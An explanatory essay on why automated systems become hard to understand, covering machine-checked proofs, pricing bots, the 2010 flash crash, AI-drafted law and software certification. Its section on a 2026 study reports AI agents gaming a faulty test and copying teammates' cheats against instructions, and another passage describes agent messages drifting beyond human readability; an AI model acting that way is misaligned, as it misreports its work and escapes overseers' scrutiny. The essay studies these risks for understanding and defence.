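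In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in software proofs, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs with random and malformed input to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs. Each proof establishes that a program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Random testing can't establish this because there are too many possible inputs to try. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

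The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody will read them, and nobody needs to, because a small trusted program can check them, as with the Riemann proof. They also cover the compiled code, which is what the processor runs, so a mistake in translating the programmer's text into machine instructions couldn't go undetected. To establish whether a program can crash in these ways, a proof is better than a human reader, who would probably have missed the bugs that developers had missed for years.

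### Was the specification right?

The specification, the formal statement of what each program should do, was roughly "never crash", and a useless program can meet that. For example, a library meant to turn compressed files into pictures could pass by returning a blank square for every file.

The guarantee also covers only the code that the test programs reach, and it holds for a model of a computer, in this case one with a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers use other kinds of processor. If the model leaves out something that real hardware does, the proof doesn't cover it. Thompson's circuit is an extreme example, because a proof based on its wiring diagram would have shown that the puzzling cells could safely be removed.

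The specification "never crash" is short and means the same thing for every library, so people can state it once and check it carefully. Theorem hopes to extend this to other work by having people define, once for each type of task, a procedure that generates the specifications. In its demonstration, Theorem translated formal proofs from one proof assistant, Rocq, into another, Lean. The original proof determines what the translation should mean, so the same rule can apply to every case.

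New software has no original to compare it with. A complete specification of an airline's booking program, for example, would have to include every special rule, even the one for a baby who turns two mid-trip. Whoever wrote it would need much of the understanding that the airline had hoped to do without. AI could draft the specification, but a person who knows the business would then have to read it closely enough to notice any missing rules.

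## Why do interacting automated systems become opaque even when each part is simple?

Even a program short enough for anyone to read can produce results nobody intended once another program reacts to it. In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies on Amazon started at about $35, but two sellers were offering new ones for well over a million dollars each.

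### Two pricing rules and a $23 million book

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen attributes the price to two simple rules. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together the rules raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). At that rate a book listed at $135 passes $23 million in 51 days. The more expensive copy peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed, falling to $134.97.

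Each rule made sense for the seller who used it. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if anyone placed an order, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. Prices rose only because the two factors multiplied to more than 1. If bordeebook had added a tenth of a per cent instead of 27 per cent, both prices would have drifted slowly down. Nobody could have predicted which way prices would go by inspecting just one of the programs.

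Eisen could reconstruct both rules from public prices because there were only two sellers and their multipliers never changed. He expected more sellers to produce stranger results that would be harder to work out.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Some pricing programs learn their own rules. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had two such programs compete in a simulated market. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the last round, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each entry estimated the long-run profit from that choice, and the program corrected one entry after every round. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they settled on prices well above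 the competitive level and usually earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both raised their prices back to the old level. This response made undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels hold together.

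These programs were fairly small and fully open to inspection. With 15 possible prices, each table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. A reader of one table could see that the program responded to a price cut by cutting its own price, but a fiercely competitive seller does the same. Calvano and colleagues recognised the punishment only because they could interfere with one program and watch the pair's prices recover.

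The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, far more than would be practical for most shops. Language models seem to need much less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on GPT-4 soon reached high prices, and that harmless-looking phrases in their instructions affected how high those prices were. Some evidence also comes from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had apparently adopted pricing software, but not after only one had.

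The same high profits can also have different causes. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) gave Q-learning programs private information about the value of a simulated share. Such traders earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, because heavy trading moves the price and reveals their information. The programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, they used a threat like the one Calvano found, responding to suspicious price movements with a period of aggressive trading. When random trading was heavy, this threat could not work because no program could detect whether a rival had traded aggressively. The programs still traded cautiously, because one that traded aggressively and lost through bad luck tended to abandon that strategy permanently. An investigator who saw only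 the profits could not tell which had happened, and a ban on threats would not prevent the second.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-studied case of interacting programs going wrong in a real market lasted about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the joint report by US regulators. The report's account begins at 2.32 pm New York time, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.

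High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them, often to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for about 15 seconds of this trading. The fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Because the fund's program sold in proportion to volume, this trading made it sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived. Its sales in turn gave the fast traders more contracts to pass on, so each rule's output fed the other, as with the book.

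By 2:45:28 pm, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within about four minutes.

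Kirilenko and colleagues later examined every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. The high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same statistical relationship to price movements during the crash as before it. Their programs were probably following their usual rules, so anyone who inspected those rules on 5 May would have found nothing new to worry about. The difference on 6 May was the size of the sale. The fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, but the fast traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000.

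### Why the cause is still in dispute

The regulators issued a preliminary report after twelve days, but the SEC (2010) and its partner agency did not publish the full report until 1 October, nearly five months after the crash. On the same day, CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the volume on the day of the crash. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists several other mechanisms that economists proposed, including a loop in which thin trading makes prices less informative, which drives more traders away. Another study, described in INSEAD Knowledge, found that just before the crash, prices for the same stock stopped matching across exchanges, and that the first stocks affected were the first to crash.

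In 2015 the US government also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) announced that he had admitted spoofing on the day of the crash, when his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the E-mini market. He cancelled them at 2.40 pm, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall.

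Aldrich and colleagues think Sarao very probably didn't cause the crash. They examined the market's order records to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. Their data fit the regulators' first explanation, a large sale in an already unsettled market. But they can't rule Sarao out, because some program may have responded to orders like his, and analysts don't have access to the programs. They also discovered that reports of trades in a large index fund became increasingly delayed from about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the delay helped cause the crash or was only a symptom of it.

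Detailed trading data does not always reveal why a market moved. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds swung sharply. Officials examined the trading of individual participants but found no "clear, single cause", according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*.

### Too fast to watch, or too alike

People had time to notice the flash crash, but Neil Johnson and colleagues searched share prices for events that ended before anyone could react. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a preprint of a paper they published the next year, they examined prices from January 2006 to February 2011 and counted 18,520 crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, or about 14 per trading day. According to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, they counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in a row in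 one direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent. Crashes were especially frequent at durations below 0.65 seconds, and spikes at durations below 0.95 seconds. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that only machines were trading at those speeds.

Johnson argues that programs have time only for simple strategies at such speeds, so many of them use the same one and place the same orders at once. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* puts more of the blame on market rules, particularly a type of order that lets a trader sweep through one exchange's prices without checking for better ones elsewhere. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) reports that such events occur on exchanges around the world and that researchers still disagree about their mechanisms.

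Trading agents built on language models are far slower, but they may be just as uniform. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a market in which each agent manages 300 shares for one small investor and decides whether to trade every four minutes. Agents that sell do so all at once, because the language models did this when the researchers tested them. In the same simulated market, an ordinary program that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes pushes the price down by 9.2 per cent before it recovers. About 730 agents would together hold that many shares, and if one false headline convinced them all, they would sell out within a single four-minute cycle. The simulation resembles a thinly traded stock, so a large company's shares could absorb much more. An agent that waited for a second source would ignore a headline from only one outlet, but it would still be vulnerable to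 a false story that several outlets repeated.

### Messages that people can't read

Pricing and trading programs affect one another mainly through prices. AI agents also exchange messages, which an overseer can read as long as they are in ordinary language, but they may not stay that way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the failures it examines.

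One reason to expect such drift is that every word agents exchange takes time and computing power. If developers reward a team of agents for finishing work quickly and cheaply, they favor shorter messages. Agents that have worked together before can shorten their messages further by referring to shared history. A few characters might then stand for "handle this the way we handled last month's disputed invoice, but skip the second check". An outsider who didn't know that history couldn't understand the message, even though no agent was trying to hide anything. Doctors and pilots use shorthand for the same reason, but newcomers can ask them what it means, and their professions publish glossaries.

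Early experiments support part of this. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to negotiate with each other in English. When both programs learned at once, their language drifted away from English, which the researchers avoided by keeping one program fixed. But agents don't always compress their messages. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni and colleagues had neural networks invent a code. The networks used the longest messages for the most common meanings, the reverse of human languages, and switched to short ones only when the researchers penalised length. So private shorthand is likely where somebody rewards brevity. A developer could reward readability instead, though this would make the agents somewhat slower. Both experiments used small networks trained from scratch for one task, so they are weak evidence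 of how far today's agents will drift.

### A cheat that spread from agent to agent

Agents can also influence one another through material that anyone can read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to bypass tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

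In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. The figures below all come from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
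| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 11 per cent of the others cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent did so three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12 per cent.

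A developer who tested this model alone would have correctly concluded that it rarely cheats when working alone. Its parameters and instructions were the same when it worked with teammates. Even honest teammates could increase cheating. In another experiment, agents cheated 14 per cent of the time after seeing six teammates submit correct code and fail, but never after seeing an empty record.

The effect has limits. All the networks ran on the same model, and when their agents moved on to a second problem, every one of them followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 trials, and reported the faulty test each time. Part of the effect did not depend on seeing teammates' work. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Testing a single agent would have caught this, provided the test used the same wording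 as the real job.

### What logs, simulations and circuit breakers recover

A log records what each part of a system did and when. In the case of the two booksellers, an observer could work out the rules from a list of prices. The flash crash left an enormous log, but researchers with access to it still disagree about whether the crash would have happened without the fund's sale or without Sarao. They can't read the answer directly from the log, because it records only what did happen.

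Researchers can try to find the cause of a flash crash by simulating the same events with one thing changed. In the model built by Aldrich and colleagues, a large sale produces a crash, and the risk depends on the ratio of fast traders to slower ones who trade on what a share is really worth. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) produces a similar crash and recovery with traders who have no strategy at all, which suggests that a crash doesn't require clever programs. But that model doesn't reproduce the long period of volatility that followed the real crash, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that theirs isn't the only possible explanation. When several models can produce the same crash, reproducing it doesn't show which model describes the market.

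AI agents are easier to study than a market in this respect, because a researcher can rerun the real system instead of a model of it. Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. They copied it more often when it was labelled "accepted", which suggests that they treated acceptance as permission. Most also copied it when it was labelled "rejected", so they may have needed only an example of code that passed. This explanation is partial, but it rests on firmer evidence than any account of the flash crash. The experiment was possible because Vaid controlled every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that once agents from different companies deal with one another, failures can arise that "no single organisation's controls can reach". The logs may also be split among those companies.

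Circuit breakers halt trading automatically after a large price movement, without anyone having to explain the movement first. In Perrow's terms, they loosen a tightly coupled system. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' finding that none of the market-wide breakers tripped during the flash crash. The first threshold was then a 10 per cent fall, and it is now 7 per cent. Individual shares also have moving price limits. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at a limit for 15 seconds. The market-wide breakers halted trading several times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the industry's MWCB Working Group concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market.

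A circuit breaker contains the damage in the same way whether the cause is a huge sale, a spoofer or a late data feed. But people need to understand something about what went wrong to know whether the breaker worked. The usual account credits the five-second pause with ending the flash crash. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the new labels on late trade reports may have mattered more, or that the recovery needed both. If so, the same pause might not stop the next crash.

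Agent networks have no price to watch, so it is less clear what should trigger a circuit breaker. Checking each submission isn't enough. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats it read, yet a third of the agents that saw a cheat copied it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings from honest agents reach the team before the system accepts anything. The experiments did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

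## Can people know the law when machines draft and apply it?

People can't obey a law unless they can find out what it requires, whereas a trader can make money in a market without knowing why prices move. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller treated people's ability to find out what a law requires as part of what makes it law. He told a story about a king named Rex who tries to give his subjects laws and fails in eight ways. Rex writes a code but keeps it secret, for example, and later changes his laws so often that nobody can keep up.

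Fuller drew a condition from each failure. Laws must be general, published and clear. They must apply to future conduct, must not contradict one another and must not demand the impossible. They must stay reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as written. Every legal system falls short somewhere, but Fuller thought a system that failed completely on any one condition wouldn't deserve to be called law. When AI drafts or applies the law, the conditions most at stake are publication, clarity, consistency, stability, and agreement between a rule and its application.

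### Law was outgrowing its readers before AI

*Complex societies and the growth of the law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measured the federal statutes of the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. The US statutes grew by 51 per cent, to 21.2 million words, and the German ones by 64 per cent, to 7.4 million. Reading the US statutes at 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would take about eight months. That excludes court rulings, state laws and the regulations that agencies write to fill in the details.

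The number of references from one provision to another also rose, by 53 per cent in the United States and 81 per cent in Germany, so readers more often have to assemble a rule from several places. Katz and colleagues did not measure how well people understood the texts, but it is hard to see how these changes could have made the law easier to know. They traced most of the growth to the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it, so much of the complexity came with benefits that people wanted.

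### Who reviews a machine's draft?

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used a 289-character prompt to ask ChatGPT for a law that would stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT added suggestions of its own, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Rosário submitted the text unchanged and did not tell his colleagues where it came from, according to Jeantet and Savarese's *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (2023). Several committees examined the bill and all 36 council members approved it, according to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*. Rosário revealed the law's origin six days after it took effect, and said the council would never have voted on it if he had done so earlier.

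The ordinance did well by Fuller's standards, since it was public, short and about a simple matter. People also reviewed it, though they didn't know a chatbot had written it. But if a resident had asked why a clause was there, the councillor who proposed the ordinance might have had no answer except that the chatbot had produced it. This matters little for a law about water meters, but it could matter more for a tax code, where courts and officials may need to know a provision's purpose before they can apply it to a case nobody foresaw.

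The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that will use AI to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services. The system will track the laws' daily effects and "regularly suggest updates", according to the Dubai Media Office. The government expects to issue legislation up to 70 per cent faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. Under a government white paper described by Pinsent Masons, AI would draft new laws within limits that people set, and people would review the drafts. AI would also find conflicts and redundancies that are otherwise hard to detect. That could make the law more consistent, but frequent updates could also make it less stable, as they did under King Rex.

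Virginia has already used AI to check whether its regulations are consistent with the statutes that authorise them, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. The AI looked for mismatches such as a $200 fee where the statute allows only $100, and officials then decided what to change. Such a mismatch is what Fuller meant by officials failing to apply the law as written, and few people would have the patience to search thousands of pages for one.

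In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft regulations. The department's rules cover matters such as aircraft safety and gas pipelines. The presenter at a staff demonstration said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, which one employee took to mean that staff would become proofreaders. The sample document the presenter generated looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The department's general counsel said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

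US agencies have to give reasons for their rules, and courts can strike down arbitrary ones. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that proofreading a model's draft would not satisfy these requirements, though no court has tested the argument. Ascher's earlier *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* urges the public to ask agencies which model they used, what instructions they gave it and how they checked the results. Agencies may not have kept this information, since under US National Archives guidance, using AI does not automatically create a federal record, according to Graham (2026) in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*.

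Review also takes experienced people, and they are scarce. An adviser to the US House of Representatives' drafting office told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-written bills than they would writing them from scratch. The office has 78 lawyers, 58 per cent of whom have served for less than ten years (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). Gizmodo reports that requests to the office were 72 per cent higher in 2025 than two years earlier, though nobody has shown how much of that increase is due to AI. At the Agriculture Department, an official said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

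The legal scholar Ryan Calo told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws*, that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. But an intern's supervisor can ask her what she was trying to do. The president of the European Parliament has told members that AI may help them draft amendments but that they remain personally responsible for their decisions, Kitson (2026) reports in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. Voters then know whom to blame for a bad law, but the member may still be unable to explain it.

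### A speed limit for one driver

The examples so far all end in a text that anyone can read. Some legal scholars expect AI to replace such texts with instructions for particular people and moments. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett start from the old choice lawmakers face between rules and standards. A rule such as "no more than 80 kilometres an hour" tells drivers in advance what to do, but it is too strict on an empty road and too lenient in fog. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" fits every situation, but a driver may learn what it required only when a court decides her case. Casey and Niblett predict that legislatures will set a general goal, and software will work out what it requires in each situation and send people the answer. They call these answers *micro-directives*.

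In *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat develop the related idea of legal duties and protections that vary with the person. A careful driver might get a higher speed limit than a reckless one, and an inexperienced shopper might get more protection than an expert.

Suppose a legislature replaces the 80 km/h limit on a country road with a rule that no driver's risk of injuring someone may exceed one in five million per kilometre. A model estimates the risk from the driver's record, the car, the traffic and the weather. At 6.40 on a wet evening, Ana, who has had her licence for five months, sees a limit of 61 on her dashboard. Her neighbour, driving just behind her with a twenty-year record of safe driving, sees 78. The rain stops at 6.47 and Ana's limit rises to 68. Two minutes later she brakes hard for a deer, the model treats this as careless driving, and her limit falls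 to 57. The car reports that she is doing 63, and she gets a fine.

| Fuller's condition | A posted limit of 80 | Ana's personal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone can see the sign | The goal is public, but each limit goes to one driver |
| Clarity | Clear | Clear on the road, but unknown before she sets out |
| Consistency | Everyone gets the same number | Ana can't tell whether similar drivers get similar limits |
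| Stability | The limit lasts for years | The limit may last for minutes |
| Agreement between rule and application | Ana can compare her fine with the sign | Ana can compare her fine with the dashboard, but not the dashboard with the law |

The last condition is the most deceptive because the fine matches the number on the dashboard perfectly, but that number is already an application of the law. The law itself is the goal about risk. To show that 57 was the wrong number, Ana would have to show that the model had misjudged her risk, which puts her in the same position as the plumber who was refused a loan. A right to an explanation would help her only if somebody could give her a true explanation that she could understand.

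A rule can be tailored without causing this problem. France already lowers its motorway speed limit in rain and for new drivers, and any driver can read those rules, plan a journey around them and campaign against them. The same model applies to everybody, so defenders of personalized law can rightly say that Ana's limit also comes from a general rule. But people have little to discuss if nobody can state how the model's inputs produce that limit. A legislature could require a published table with perhaps five factors. The table would probably be less accurate, though perhaps not by much if the evidence on simple models for scoring people also holds for driving.

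### Contracts and filings that machines write and read

Private agreements also create legal duties, and AI systems can now negotiate them. In November 2023 the British company Luminance demonstrated two AI systems negotiating a confidentiality agreement, with people needed only to sign it. If nobody at either company reads such an agreement, both companies could take on duties their staff don't know about.

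Courts have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off its supply of market prices. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 fell back on a price its programmer had set for such an emergency and sold the currency ether for about 250 times the market rate. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing among other things that the contracts rested on a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. To decide whether the firm had known of any mistake, the majority asked what its programmer had known and believed, mainly when he wrote the program. This made sense because the program only did what he had specified, and he could explain in court why he had chosen that price. An agent built on a language model has no programmer who chose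 the terms, so a court that asked the same question might find nobody able to answer it.

Some companies already word their compliance filings partly for machines, though people can still read them. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2020), Sean Cao and colleagues studied the reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. Companies whose reports were likely to have many machine readers made them easier for software to process and avoided words that the software was known to count as negative.

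The same may be happening in public consultation. Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo opposing AI in rulemaking, reports that a Californian air-quality authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to analyse the comments it receives, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. If AI writes the comments, sorts them and drafts the replies, an agency can formally complete a consultation without any official learning what the public thinks.

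### Being told the rule and being able to read it

A powerful reply to all this is that hardly anyone read the law before either. A tenant who wants to know whether her landlord may keep her deposit can now ask an AI model and get an answer in seconds, in her own language. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that she uses AI to turn complex bills into explanations for her constituents. PRIA's *HHS Seeks Input on AI to Revolutionize Patient Care Speed* describes a commercial service that offers to compare each new federal rule with a household's finances and report what the rule means for that household. If such answers are reliable, ordinary people may soon know more about their legal position than they ever have. Personalized law goes further, because Ana doesn't have to ask.

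Fuller gave several reasons why a state should publish laws that few people will read. The few who read them set an example that others follow. Publication also lets the public criticise the laws and check whether officials are obeying them. An AI adviser could guide people's conduct much better than the example of a few well-informed neighbours. But an instruction addressed to one person does little to help the public criticise laws or check officials, because both require a rule that many people can read and compare with many cases.

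In the 1969 edition of his book, Fuller also distinguished law from managerial direction. A manager tells subordinates what to do to achieve the manager's aims, whereas law mostly gives people general rules within which they pursue their own. Ana's dashboard is closer to management because it gives her exact instructions, but she can't use it to plan next week's journey or to argue that new drivers deserve better treatment.

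In *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) and later work, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that modern legal protection grew out of printed text. Because a text needs interpretation, the person subject to it can propose a different reading and ask a judge to choose. Ana could argue that 63 was a "reasonable speed", but she can't argue about the meaning of "57". On this view, some of the vagueness that Fuller would count against a law also protects the people who live under it. Hildebrandt also warns that rules fixed in computer code "freeze" the future, and that systems trained on old decisions carry past patterns into new ones.

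Hildebrandt's argument is less reassuring for people who can't afford a lawyer, because the right to contest a reading of the law is worth little to someone who never reaches a judge. An AI adviser could protect them better than the printed text has. The tenant's adviser can quote the clause on deposits, suggest a reading that favours her and draft her claim. Her landlord can read the same clause, a newspaper can call it unfair, and the legislature can change it. The reply therefore succeeds where AI helps people use a general rule, but not where an instruction replaces the rule. In that case, Ana and her fellow drivers could still vote to change the permitted risk or to stop the model from using age, but they couldn't point to the part of the rule that had treated them badly.

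Even the tenant's position could get worse over time. The effort of writing and reading law has always limited its length somewhat, and AI reduces that effort. If every citizen and official has an adviser that can cope with a statute ten times as long, legislators lose a reason to keep it short. People could then criticise the law only with the help of the machine that explains it. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and the measurements of growth by Katz and colleagues end before language models came into wide use. Repeating their count for the years since 2022 would show whether growth has sped up.

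## What can regulators and auditors vouch for when they cannot understand the system?

Passengers can't inspect an aircraft themselves, so they rely on an aviation authority to certify it. The authority's staff don't understand every part of the aircraft either. They can still vouch for it, but how reliable their certificate is depends on what they checked and what they took on trust.

| Way of certifying | What the certifier examines | What the certifier takes on trust |
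|---|---|---|
| Testing performance | The results of trials | The system will behave in use as it did in the trials |
| Inspecting the process | How the maker designed, reviewed and tested the system | Careful work produces a safe system |
| Proving properties | A formal proof that the system meets a specification | The specification covers what matters |
| Requiring a safety case | The maker's structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each step | The argument leaves out no serious hazard |
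| Delegating to the maker | The maker's competence to do the checking | The maker will report what it finds |

Regulators usually combine several of these. The EU AI Act, for instance, lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, but it also specifies what they must test and document.

### How many trials are enough?

Testing requires the least understanding of the system. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less. This requires np to be at least about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials in a row without a failure.

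Testing is manageable for many purposes. The plumber's bank needs about 3,000 decisions without a wrongful refusal to show that its model wrongly refuses fewer than one applicant in a thousand. It also needs a way to tell which refusals were wrong. But aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and showing that by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

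Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

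They also examined the obvious shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. The trend suggested that 23 fixes would be enough, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years. Another shortcut is to test faster than real time, which helps only with systems that act rarely. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to wait about 16 months for a failure at the target rate. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would run no faster than real time.

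Aviation authorities therefore rely heavily on inspecting how software is developed. For the most critical software, they expect developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. Nobody knows how to convert such evidence into a failure rate. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

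The arithmetic also holds only if the system stays the same after the trials and the trials resemble ordinary use. Boeing changed its system after the trials, and Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in tests than on the road.

### The 737 MAX: a function that changed

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

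Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when readings from two different kinds of sensor met its conditions. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the conditions, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing these changes. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about them, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

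A flight-control engineer could have understood MCAS without much trouble. The FAA missed the danger partly because information was concealed from it, not because the system was too complex. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about a change to MCAS. But Boeing's deception doesn't explain why some FAA staff had the information and it never reached the colleagues who needed it. In this case, disclosure to the right people might well have been enough for the FAA to see the danger.

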